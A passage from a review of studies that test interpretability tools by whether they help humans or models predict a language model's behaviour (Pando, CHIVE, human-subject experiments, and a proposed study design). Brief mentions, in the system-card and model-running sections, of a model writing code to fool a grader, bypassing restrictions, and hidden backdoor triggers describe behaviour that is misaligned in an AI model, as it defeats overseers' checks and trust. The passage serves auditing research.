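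The evidence for relevance patching is stronger on the narrower question of which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the fields in the simulator's rule matched those in the true rule, penalising both missing and extra fields. For models with no explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Accuracy rose less because the simulator also has to find the numeric thresholds and how the fields combine. A tree with four fields has 16 possible paths, so ten examples can't cover them all. At that depth, the simulator scored between 57% and 61% with every tool.

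### Why gradients helped

Zhong and colleagues explain the difference between the tools by distinguishing what a model represents from what it uses. A model that reads about a car represents its brand, colour and price whether or not they affect the model's decision. A simulator needs to know which of these affect the decision in order to predict it.

They tested this idea on the 80 car models with no explanation, by measuring why the tools' scores varied for the two-valued fields. Whether a field was in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% in the gradient's. For the logit lens, it accounted for only 2%, while the identity of the field accounted for 47%, so "condition" tended to get a similar score whether or not the model used it. The SAE tool's scores depended on neither. Another version of that tool picked out features about BMWs and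 car safety, which are active whenever the text is about such cars.

The analysis doesn't cover circuit tracing, which is meant to show how the answer is computed. The circuit-tracing graphs were so large that the researchers had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens, and the simulator may have been unable to find the useful part.

The researchers also had a coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the simulator. It ran 78 experiments, and more than 45 of the changes it tried, including several with SAE features, didn't help. The final version combined relevance patching with the model's own explanation and a list of simple candidate rules. It beat relevance patching alone by only one or two points.

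In one of the paper's tests, a model answered questions about cars based only on fuel economy. Among the ten examples, every car with 30 miles per gallon or less got a yes and every car with 35 or more got a no. The simulator put the threshold at 32 and matched the model on 97% of the other cars. In another test, the model used drivetrain, colour and horsepower. The simulator wrote that the answer was yes for white cars with front-wheel drive, missed horsepower, and was right 75% of the time.

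Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail on such simple rules are unlikely to solve harder problems in real audits. This is reasonable for a tool that should work on any network, but Pando may not be an easy case for SAEs, because the researchers used existing autoencoders, which fit the original Gemma better than a version with a new rule. The tools that had failed still gave no significant gain when the researchers mixed general text into the fine-tuning to keep the network closer to the original. But narrow fine-tuning might also store a rule differently from how ordinary training stores a behaviour, so it would also be useful to test the tools on behaviour that was not planted.

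### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected such behaviours with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). The work came out of a research fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. The pipeline has four steps:

1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
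2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time.
3. Opus then looks for the cause by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways. The target model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support Opus's explanation, and the researchers discard the weaker investigations.

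One behaviour was a coding mistake by Gemma 3 27B. A user asked it to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The misleading names seem to have been the cause, because the mistake persisted when Opus presented the function without the surrounding script.

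The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a specific edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Many of the false claims look plausible because they come from edits that Opus had selected as worth testing. After the researchers removed vague, irreproducible and confounded cases, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained, roughly half of them true.

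The simulator was a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation, a description of the behaviour, how often the behaviour occurred, and the proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. This is the transcript-only baseline. In the other conditions, the simulator could also query one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
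- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of the activity at a chosen word.
- An SAE lists the most active learned features at a chosen word, with their descriptions.

The simulator could not edit the prompt or the model's activity, because that would mean running the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting its result.

The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The researchers repeated the test with two simulators from other companies to check that the result didn't depend on using Claude both to write and to judge the claims.

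| Information available to the simulator | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript, and Gemini did considerably worse with two of them. The researchers varied the number of queries and the number of words the tools could describe, but no setting raised Opus's score by more than 0.004. They also had another model try overnight to improve the prompts, without success. The result was the same for a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B, for a version of it that reasons before answering, and for the full set of claims before filtering.

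All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on natural-language autoencoders. They had a strong incentive to get good results from these tools, which makes their failure to do so more convincing.

### Why reading the transcript was enough

The simulator did use the tools. With the natural-language autoencoder, it reversed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

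Karvonen and colleagues describe individual cases from earlier runs of the test. In one, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma represented MiniLM's limitation, and the simulator correctly became more confident that the edit would change nothing.

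In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The simulator wrongly concluded that Gemma had produced a famous example on its own and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the simulator had predicted correctly, based on the name appearing only in the default setting.

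The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but the researchers found explicit statements that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the simulator could see in the text.

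The same kinds of tools have done well in auditing games, where researchers fine-tune a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and investigators try to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that they work there because the secret stands out, since it shows up in the model's activity but not in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is usually something in the prompt, and the simulator needs to know whether it mattered.

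The researchers leave open whether the link between cause and behaviour is missing from the model's internal activity or is present but not brought out by current tools. They also don't know how high a simulator could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Mills and colleagues addressed this problem in ALMANACS by including explanations known to be correct. CHIVE's main test includes no such explanations, so it can't show how much a good one would have helped.

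### What this means for system cards

Anthropic uses tools like these when it writes system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that accompany new models. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues list reasons why their result may not apply to system cards. The behaviours in system cards are often more complex, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, and a network may represent them more distinctly than a mistake about parameter names. System cards also often make claims about what a model believed, and these can be useful even if they don't help predict anything.

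But they point out that such claims often imply a prediction. For example, learning that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected it. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity. They also suggest stating which evidence came from the transcript and which came only from the tool, since most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who only read the transcript.

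Another defence of the tools is that researchers can use them to find hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models that could not have seen the publication. Both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts. Although four cases are few, they suggest that hypotheses about a specific behaviour are often easy to generate and that it is harder to find out which one is right. The researchers acknowledge that the tools may be more useful for scanning large numbers of conversations for anything unusual.

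### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 37,000 and 40,000 of these claims, respectively, each about the model's own behaviour. Each model saw one of its own conversations and had to predict whether a particular edit would change what it had done. On new investigations, including some that used conversations from a different source, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of the AUROC that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved from transcripts alone.

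The training also carried over to a task it hadn't covered. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a user's opinion about who was at fault in a quarrel, and asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes on the quarrels. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of cases where the hint had changed its answer and 9% of cases where it hadn't. On exam questions it still answered yes in 53% of cases where the hint hadn't changed its answer, and the larger model seldom answered yes on the quarrels, even after training.

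To test whether these models had learned to consult their own internal states or just to predict how a model of this kind behaves, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of privileged access to internal states. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had found a small advantage for models' own explanations, but it measured whether those explanations helped another model make predictions.

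The researchers ran a test of that kind and got less encouraging results than the earlier paper. Explanations from the untrained Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of five simulators. After the models were trained on CHIVE's written explanations, their own explanations helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two papers' results comes from the tasks. The earlier paper covered decisions about structured records, while CHIVE covers odd behaviour in open-ended conversations, where the cause is harder to state as a general rule.

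### Comparing the two studies

The results of Pando and CHIVE are consistent. SAEs failed to help in both, and CHIVE's other two tools, like SAEs, read the model's activity. Only gradient methods helped in Pando, and CHIVE did not test them. A gradient estimates how the answer would respond to a change in the input, which is close to what CHIVE's simulators had to predict. Computing a gradient changes neither the prompt nor the activity, so gradient methods might fit CHIVE's rules. They could still do worse there than in Pando, because many of CHIVE's edits replace a phrase in a long conversation instead of changing the value of a named field.

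Gradient attribution helped in Pando, though it often failed to help people predict image and text classifiers, partly because Pando's rules depend on at most four of ten named fields. The scores therefore amount to a short ranked list, whereas participants who studied hotel reviews had dozens of coefficients to remember. Heat maps also helped people when the classifier followed a simple rule. Similarly, in Pando, relevance patching's advantage for models with no explanation fell from 6.5 points for rules with two fields to 3.6 points for rules with four.

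Pando had 240 models in each condition, enough to detect a gain of about five points, which Hase and Bansal's experiment would probably have missed. Some attribution methods may therefore have given people a small benefit that went undetected. Pando had no human participants, though, and the SimEvals studies suggest that a gain of this size for a machine is a poor guide to what people would learn from the same scores.

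## What these designs offer mechanistic interpretability

Pando and CHIVE judged tools by whether they improved a simulator's predictions, which is close to how mechanistic interpretability researchers define their aim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. It treats any description of what a part of a network does as a hypothesis to be tested by whether it leads to good predictions, and it criticises researchers in the field for often presenting such hypotheses as conclusions.

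The argument for treating a simulation study as evidence about a mechanism has three steps:

1. A correct account of a mechanism implies what the model does on inputs that nobody used to build the account.
2. A reader who has the account should therefore predict the model better than a reader who has seen only its behaviour.
3. If readers with the account do predict better than a fair comparison group, their gain is evidence that the account is correct.

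The strength of this evidence depends on how often a wrong account would produce the same gain. A gain multiplies the odds that the account is correct by

$$\frac{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{account correct})}{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{account wrong})}$$

If correct accounts produce a measurable gain in 60% of studies and wrong ones in 10%, a gain multiplies the odds that an account is correct by six. If wrong accounts produce a gain half the time, because they leak answers or make people read more carefully, a gain raises those odds by only a fifth. Controls such as random highlights make it less likely that a wrong account will produce a gain. The absence of a gain is weaker evidence. With the 60% and 10% figures, it multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, because correct accounts also fail to produce a gain 40% of the time.

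### Where an account applies

An account of how a model works implies nothing about inputs outside its scope, and researchers often don't know that scope. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of effort, the researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to carry out one task, but these neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a feature linked to refusing harmful requests, found by training an SAE on chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

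Neither failure means that the original account was false for the inputs used to develop it. A simulation study should state which inputs the account is supposed to cover, then test it on new inputs of that kind and on inputs that differ slightly. Otherwise, a gain in prediction accuracy shows only that the account fits data similar to the data used to develop it.

### True accounts that people can't use

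A reader may gain nothing from an entirely correct account of a model, the extreme case being a full list of its parameters. Hendrycks and Hiscott think this problem is built into mechanistic interpretability, because researchers want a detailed description of a model whose parameters fill terabytes, but also want it to fit in a person's short-term memory. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, a much smaller model would probably have been enough.

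This is a good argument against a short account of an entire model, but it doesn't rule out short accounts of single behaviours, such as the imagined chatbot's rule about the word "bomb". Simulation studies can help determine whether real behaviours have such short accounts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that a short account loses the edge cases, where the risks often are. They quote Bob Rehder of New York University, who wrote that explanations lead learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. A study can check for this by scoring typical and exceptional inputs separately. An account that improves predictions on typical inputs but worsens them on exceptions could have a positive average gain and still be dangerous to rely on.

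Researchers may still be able to test an account that people can't use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want explanations detailed enough to be "runnable", meaning that someone could turn them into a working program. Researchers could then compare the program's outputs with the model's. Sharkey and colleagues cite an example in which Cammarata and colleagues (2020) replaced the curve-detecting parts of an image classifier with handmade ones, built according to their interpretation. Tests like these show whether an account is sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, but not whether a person understands it.

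### Prediction without the mechanism

Readers can also predict a model well without knowing how it works. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers later found that the network used a method based on Fourier transforms. Someone told that the network "adds like a clock" could predict all its correct answers by ordinary arithmetic, without knowing that it uses Fourier transforms.

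Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activity at each layer. Ordinary simulation gain can only support behavioural faithfulness, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg had to assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The network that adds by Fourier transforms is a counterexample to that assumption, since a program using ordinary arithmetic would give the same answers.

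Researchers can test people's understanding of a mechanism more directly by asking them to predict the effects of interventions. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a good interpretation should let people predict what happens when someone switches a component off or on. A reader who knows only that a network does arithmetic has no basis for predicting its output after someone removes one of its Fourier components, but a reader with the correct account of the mechanism does. A different account might still lead to the same predictions, so the test inputs should include cases where plausible rival accounts lead to different ones.

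Lee and colleagues show why, using a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose one neuron determines the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and both explanations fit the training examples perfectly. They make different predictions for a sentence about a man with another job. A reader's success in predicting translations of new sentences about male doctors would support both explanations equally, though only one implies that the model is biased.

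The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* argues that requiring a mechanistic account of AI is a double standard, because doctors prescribe lithium and administer anaesthesia without fully knowing how they work. The clock rule is the better explanation for someone who only needs to predict the model's output, but the mechanism matters more to someone who wants to change the model or predict what it will do when the conditions the rule depends on no longer hold.

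### Running the model instead

People who can run a model don't need an explanation to find out what it does on a particular input. For example, typing a request into a chatbot is quicker than studying the model's features and guessing whether it will refuse.

Sharkey and colleagues reply that no finite set of tests can fully capture a model's behaviour, since some of it may appear only in circumstances nobody foresaw. For example, a model might have a backdoor that makes it behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary sampling could miss the trigger for years, but a correct account of the mechanism might identify it. They say that predicting behaviour in new situations without understanding a model's internals is "difficult (arguably impossible)".

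That claim is stronger than the evidence so far. In CHIVE, simulators who only read the transcript predicted the effects of edits well above chance, and tools that read the model's activity did not improve the predictions. CHIVE's edits were modest changes to real conversations, though, so it's unclear whether the same would hold with a hidden trigger.

A study can score predictions only on inputs that someone has run through the model, so any conclusion about other inputs is an extrapolation. But if an explanation helps people predict a model's answers even after they have seen many of them, it contains information that was hard to get from sampling.

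Sharkey and colleagues also mention the more ambitious goal of showing that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. No simulation study can establish this, because people could predict a thousand outputs correctly even if the model had such a mechanism, as long as none of the inputs triggered it.

### What researchers ask of interpretability claims

The demand for prediction is now common in the field's position papers, although their authors disagree about what should be doing the predicting. Lee and colleagues want to use interpretability to evaluate models, and argue that its claims must first be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They point out that in machine learning a "prediction" is simply a model's output, whereas in science it is an expectation that follows from a hypothesis and that observation can contradict. They rate four families of methods:

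| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are built to use expert-defined concepts, and a probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activity. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and none of the four methods is rated a clear yes for prediction.

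Sharkey and colleagues set an even higher standard: a method should beat relevant alternatives on real tasks that its developers haven't cherry-picked. They acknowledge that such evaluations are still uncommon and that current tools have not been consistently useful in them. They accept predictions made by people or by AI systems.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) criticise research that looks inside language models for something like beliefs, desires or intentions. They consider its methods too fragile and want researchers to base claims about these states on severe tests of behaviour across different contexts, with mechanistic tools used alongside those tests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead spend less on mechanistic work and study broader patterns of activity across many neurons.

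*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes a benchmark that tests how well any method, mechanistic or not, predicts a model under four increasingly difficult sets of conditions. In a pilot on a version of Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe on the model's activity fell to chance on unfamiliar data, with a Brier score of 0.501 (the squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better). Predictions based on features of the model's behaviour scored 0.104. One probe on one small model is little evidence about mechanistic methods in general, and a probe detects a correlation rather than describing a mechanism. But the ranking of methods changed between conditions, which illustrates why a study should test predictions on more than one kind of input.

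### Whether better prediction carries over to use

Even a fair test of prediction may not show whether an explanation will help people in their work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports one experiment in which people predicted an AI's decisions and another in which they made the decisions themselves with its help. The AI judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. The researchers wrote the AI's outputs themselves instead of using a real classifier, and made them wrong for six of the 24 plates.

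They also created two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, some of them wrongly, as when it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Every participant who received explanations saw one kind for 12 plates and the other for the remaining 12, and the researchers varied the order.

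In the prediction experiment, 183 people recruited online saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 other people made their own judgments about the plates. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
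| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

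People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar plates, while people who made the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients. But the second group was worse at noticing mistakes by the AI that listed ingredients, with a statistically significant difference of 15 points in the cases where the AI was wrong (p = .01). The prediction experiment did not reveal this difference, because both kinds of explanation produced the same accuracy there. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

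Buçinca and colleagues suggest that mental effort is the reason. People who have to predict what an AI will do can't avoid studying its explanations, but people who have to judge a plate can skip an explanation that looks like hard work and accept the recommendation. Participants in the prediction experiment did rate the ingredient lists as more demanding. In a smaller study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers think that having to talk about the explanations made participants pay more attention.

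The study is good evidence that people's preferences in a prediction task are a poor guide to their preferences when they use the AI. It is weaker evidence about simulation gain, because everyone in the prediction experiment saw explanations, so there was no baseline to subtract. Participants scored 64%, but they could have scored 75% by assuming that the AI's answer always matched the fat content they were shown, so they may not have understood the task well.

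Explanations did seem to help with the decisions. Participants were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with recommendations alone, compared with 46% for those without an AI. The p-value of .02 for the effect of explanations is probably too small, because it is based on treating about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. Someone who always accepted the AI's recommendation would have scored 75%.

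Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already found that people who could simulate a price model better were no better at using it. But auditing a language model differs from judging plates or apartments. An auditor often needs to predict the model, for example when deciding whether it is safe to release, so a simulation test is closer to the real task. Attention still differs, because a study participant reads one page about a few features with nothing else to do, while an auditor may have hundreds of such pages and little time.

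### People and the insides of language models

No published study seems to have tested whether seeing a language model's circuits or SAE features helps people predict its outputs. The human studies of single units used image classifiers, and Pando and CHIVE used language models rather than people as simulators.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) is the closest study. Participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, and some saw a chart of the personality those instructions would produce. To make the chart, the researchers prompted a small Llama model to show a trait, such as empathy, and then its opposite. Subtracting the model's average activity in the second case from its average in the first gave a direction for that trait. The chart showed how far the model's activity on a participant's instructions lay along each direction.

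Participants misjudged how strongly their chatbot would show 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The chart increased their trust in the chatbot but didn't change how they revised their instructions. The researchers scored these judgements against the model's internal activity, not against what the chatbot went on to write, so the study can't show whether anyone became better at predicting its behaviour. People who build such displays should worry that trust rose without evidence of better prediction.

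Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether PatchLens, a browser tool, teaches people without machine-learning training how language models work. Users can run the logit lens, one of the tools tested in Pando, and copy the activity at one point in a prompt into another prompt. For example, if they insert activity from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". The study compared 32 people who used PatchLens with 29 who used an existing teaching tool, and the difference in their knowledge afterwards was inconclusive. Twenty-one PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with one person in the other group.

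An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students showed what might go wrong in a prediction test. Nine of the ten who finished found something interesting in the model's layers, but they had trouble generalising from it. One student noticed that the model considered "steward" when completing a list of male and female job titles, but wasn't sure how to use this to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior". People need to draw such conclusions to predict outputs on new prompts.

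*ConceptViz (2025)* describes a tool for exploring SAE features and reports a study of it with 12 computer science students. The study measured how well the tool helped them understand features and how easy it was to use, but not whether it helped them predict what the model would do.

### A study that could fill the gap

The following design is this reference's own construction, based on the failures of earlier studies. Nobody appears to have run it.

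Suppose researchers claim that two SAE features largely determine whether a chatbot refuses a request. One responds to mentions of weapons and makes refusal more likely, and the other responds to fiction and makes it less likely. If the claim is right, the chatbot should refuse a harmless question about bomb shelters and agree to write a thriller scene about a bomb. The researchers describe on one page what activates each feature, how much removing it changes the refusal rate, and what happens when both are active.

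Researchers randomly divide participants into four groups. Everyone sees the same 20 requests and the chatbot's responses, both before and after the researchers remove each feature.

- The behaviour group sees only these examples, with the features labelled "part 1" and "part 2".
- The account group also reads the researchers' page.
- The sham group reads a similar page about two other features. These are active on the same requests, but removing them doesn't change the refusals.
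- The outside group reads a page of the same length by a language model that could question the chatbot as often as it liked but had no access to its internals.

Participants then predict whether the chatbot will refuse each of 40 new requests. Afterwards, they each make ten predictions about what it will do with one feature removed. The researchers analyse those ten separately as a test of the mechanism.

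Refusals have no true label to use in balancing the requests, so people who have never seen the chatbot's responses first guess whether it will refuse each request. The researchers then choose equal numbers of requests that it refuses as expected, refuses unexpectedly, answers as expected and answers unexpectedly. Someone who relies on common sense, or always predicts a refusal, will be right half the time.

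| Design choice | Earlier failure |
|---|---|
| Every group sees the same examples of behaviour | In the 2018 study of questions about pictures, people improved just by seeing the model's answers |
| Each person belongs to one group and takes the test once | Hase and Bansal could not separate the effect of explanations from that of practice |
| The page is about the chatbot in general, never about the request being tested | LIME's printouts gave away the output |
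| The page stays on the screen | Students in the 2020 experiment forgot what they had learned |
| The account covers as few features as possible | People in the SimEvals pilots struggled with three or more |
| A sham page | Random highlights improved one of Pruthi and colleagues' student models by 4.7 points |
| An outside page | Most of the benefit of a language model's explanations also came from other models' explanations |
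| 400 test requests, of which each person sees 40 | Everyone in the chocolate-bar study judged the same ten reviews |
| Half the requests differ in format from those used to find the features | The Chinchilla neurons did worse when the format changed |
| Only requests that get the same result in at least 27 of 30 runs | Inconsistent models limit how well anyone can predict them |

The last choice removes borderline requests, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. Researchers could test those separately by asking for probabilities.

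Because the requests are balanced, the behaviour group will probably do little better than chance. Detecting a rise from 55% to 60% would take about 1,530 answers per group by the formula applied earlier to Hase and Bansal's experiment, if all the answers were independent. To allow for the similarity between one person's answers, researchers have to multiply this number by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With 40 answers and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95 and each group needs about 113 people. The correlation is a guess that a pilot would have to check. If it were 0.10, each group would need about 188.

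The group given the account should have to outperform all three other groups. This requirement makes false positives rarer, so the study needs no further correction for the three comparisons, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss. With the lower correlation, the study would need about 173 people per group, or nearly 700 in total, to have at least an 80% chance of passing all three comparisons. Colin and colleagues analysed a similar number in their image study.

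If the account group beats only the behaviour group, the page may have helped simply by making people think harder. If it beats the sham group but not the outside group, the account probably contains true information about the chatbot, but researchers could have got equally useful information without looking inside the chatbot. The comparison with the outside group is the one that matters for most practical purposes, and the one current tools seem most likely to fail.

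### When people are needed

If the account is precise enough to run as a program, researchers should compare its predictions with the chatbot's refusals before recruiting 700 people. If the program predicts poorly on new requests, the account is wrong or incomplete, and testing it with human readers won't fix that.

The next step is to run all four conditions with several language models as simulators. They are good enough for judging whether a page contains usable information, and they are the only practical choice for comparing thousands of features. Researchers should also include a copy of the chatbot trained to follow a known rule, along with a page that correctly describes the rule in the same format. As Zhong and colleagues note about Pando, planting a rule in a model provides an exact standard for comparison. If simulators can't use the correct page, their failure with the real one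 is weak evidence against it. Im and colleagues' participants often couldn't use heat maps that contained the answers, so a small group of people should be tested with the correct page too.

Machine scores also depend on presentation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* changed the layout of ConSim's prompts, and scores rose significantly for eight of ten prompt types. The ranking of the prompt types stayed much the same (correlation 0.87). In five of six prompt types, describing concepts with lists of words also worked better than having a language model describe them. These results, like the SimEvals comparisons with people, suggest trusting machines more to rank explanations than to estimate how much an explanation helps.

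Claims about people need to be tested on people. If a developer says that a feature display helps staff anticipate a chatbot's behaviour, showing that it improves GPT-5's predictions doesn't support that claim, since earlier machine gains of a few points did not appear in human tests. A claim that the display improves decisions needs a further test like the one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which participants do the real task and can ignore the explanation. For example, auditors could decide which of the chatbot's planned uses need extra safeguards, with the option of consulting the display, and the researchers could check their decisions against the chatbot's later behaviour.

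If an explanation will be used only by another program, such as an automated auditor that searches a model for problems, human participants add little. The machine simulator is then the intended user, so researchers can measure directly whether the explanation helps it.
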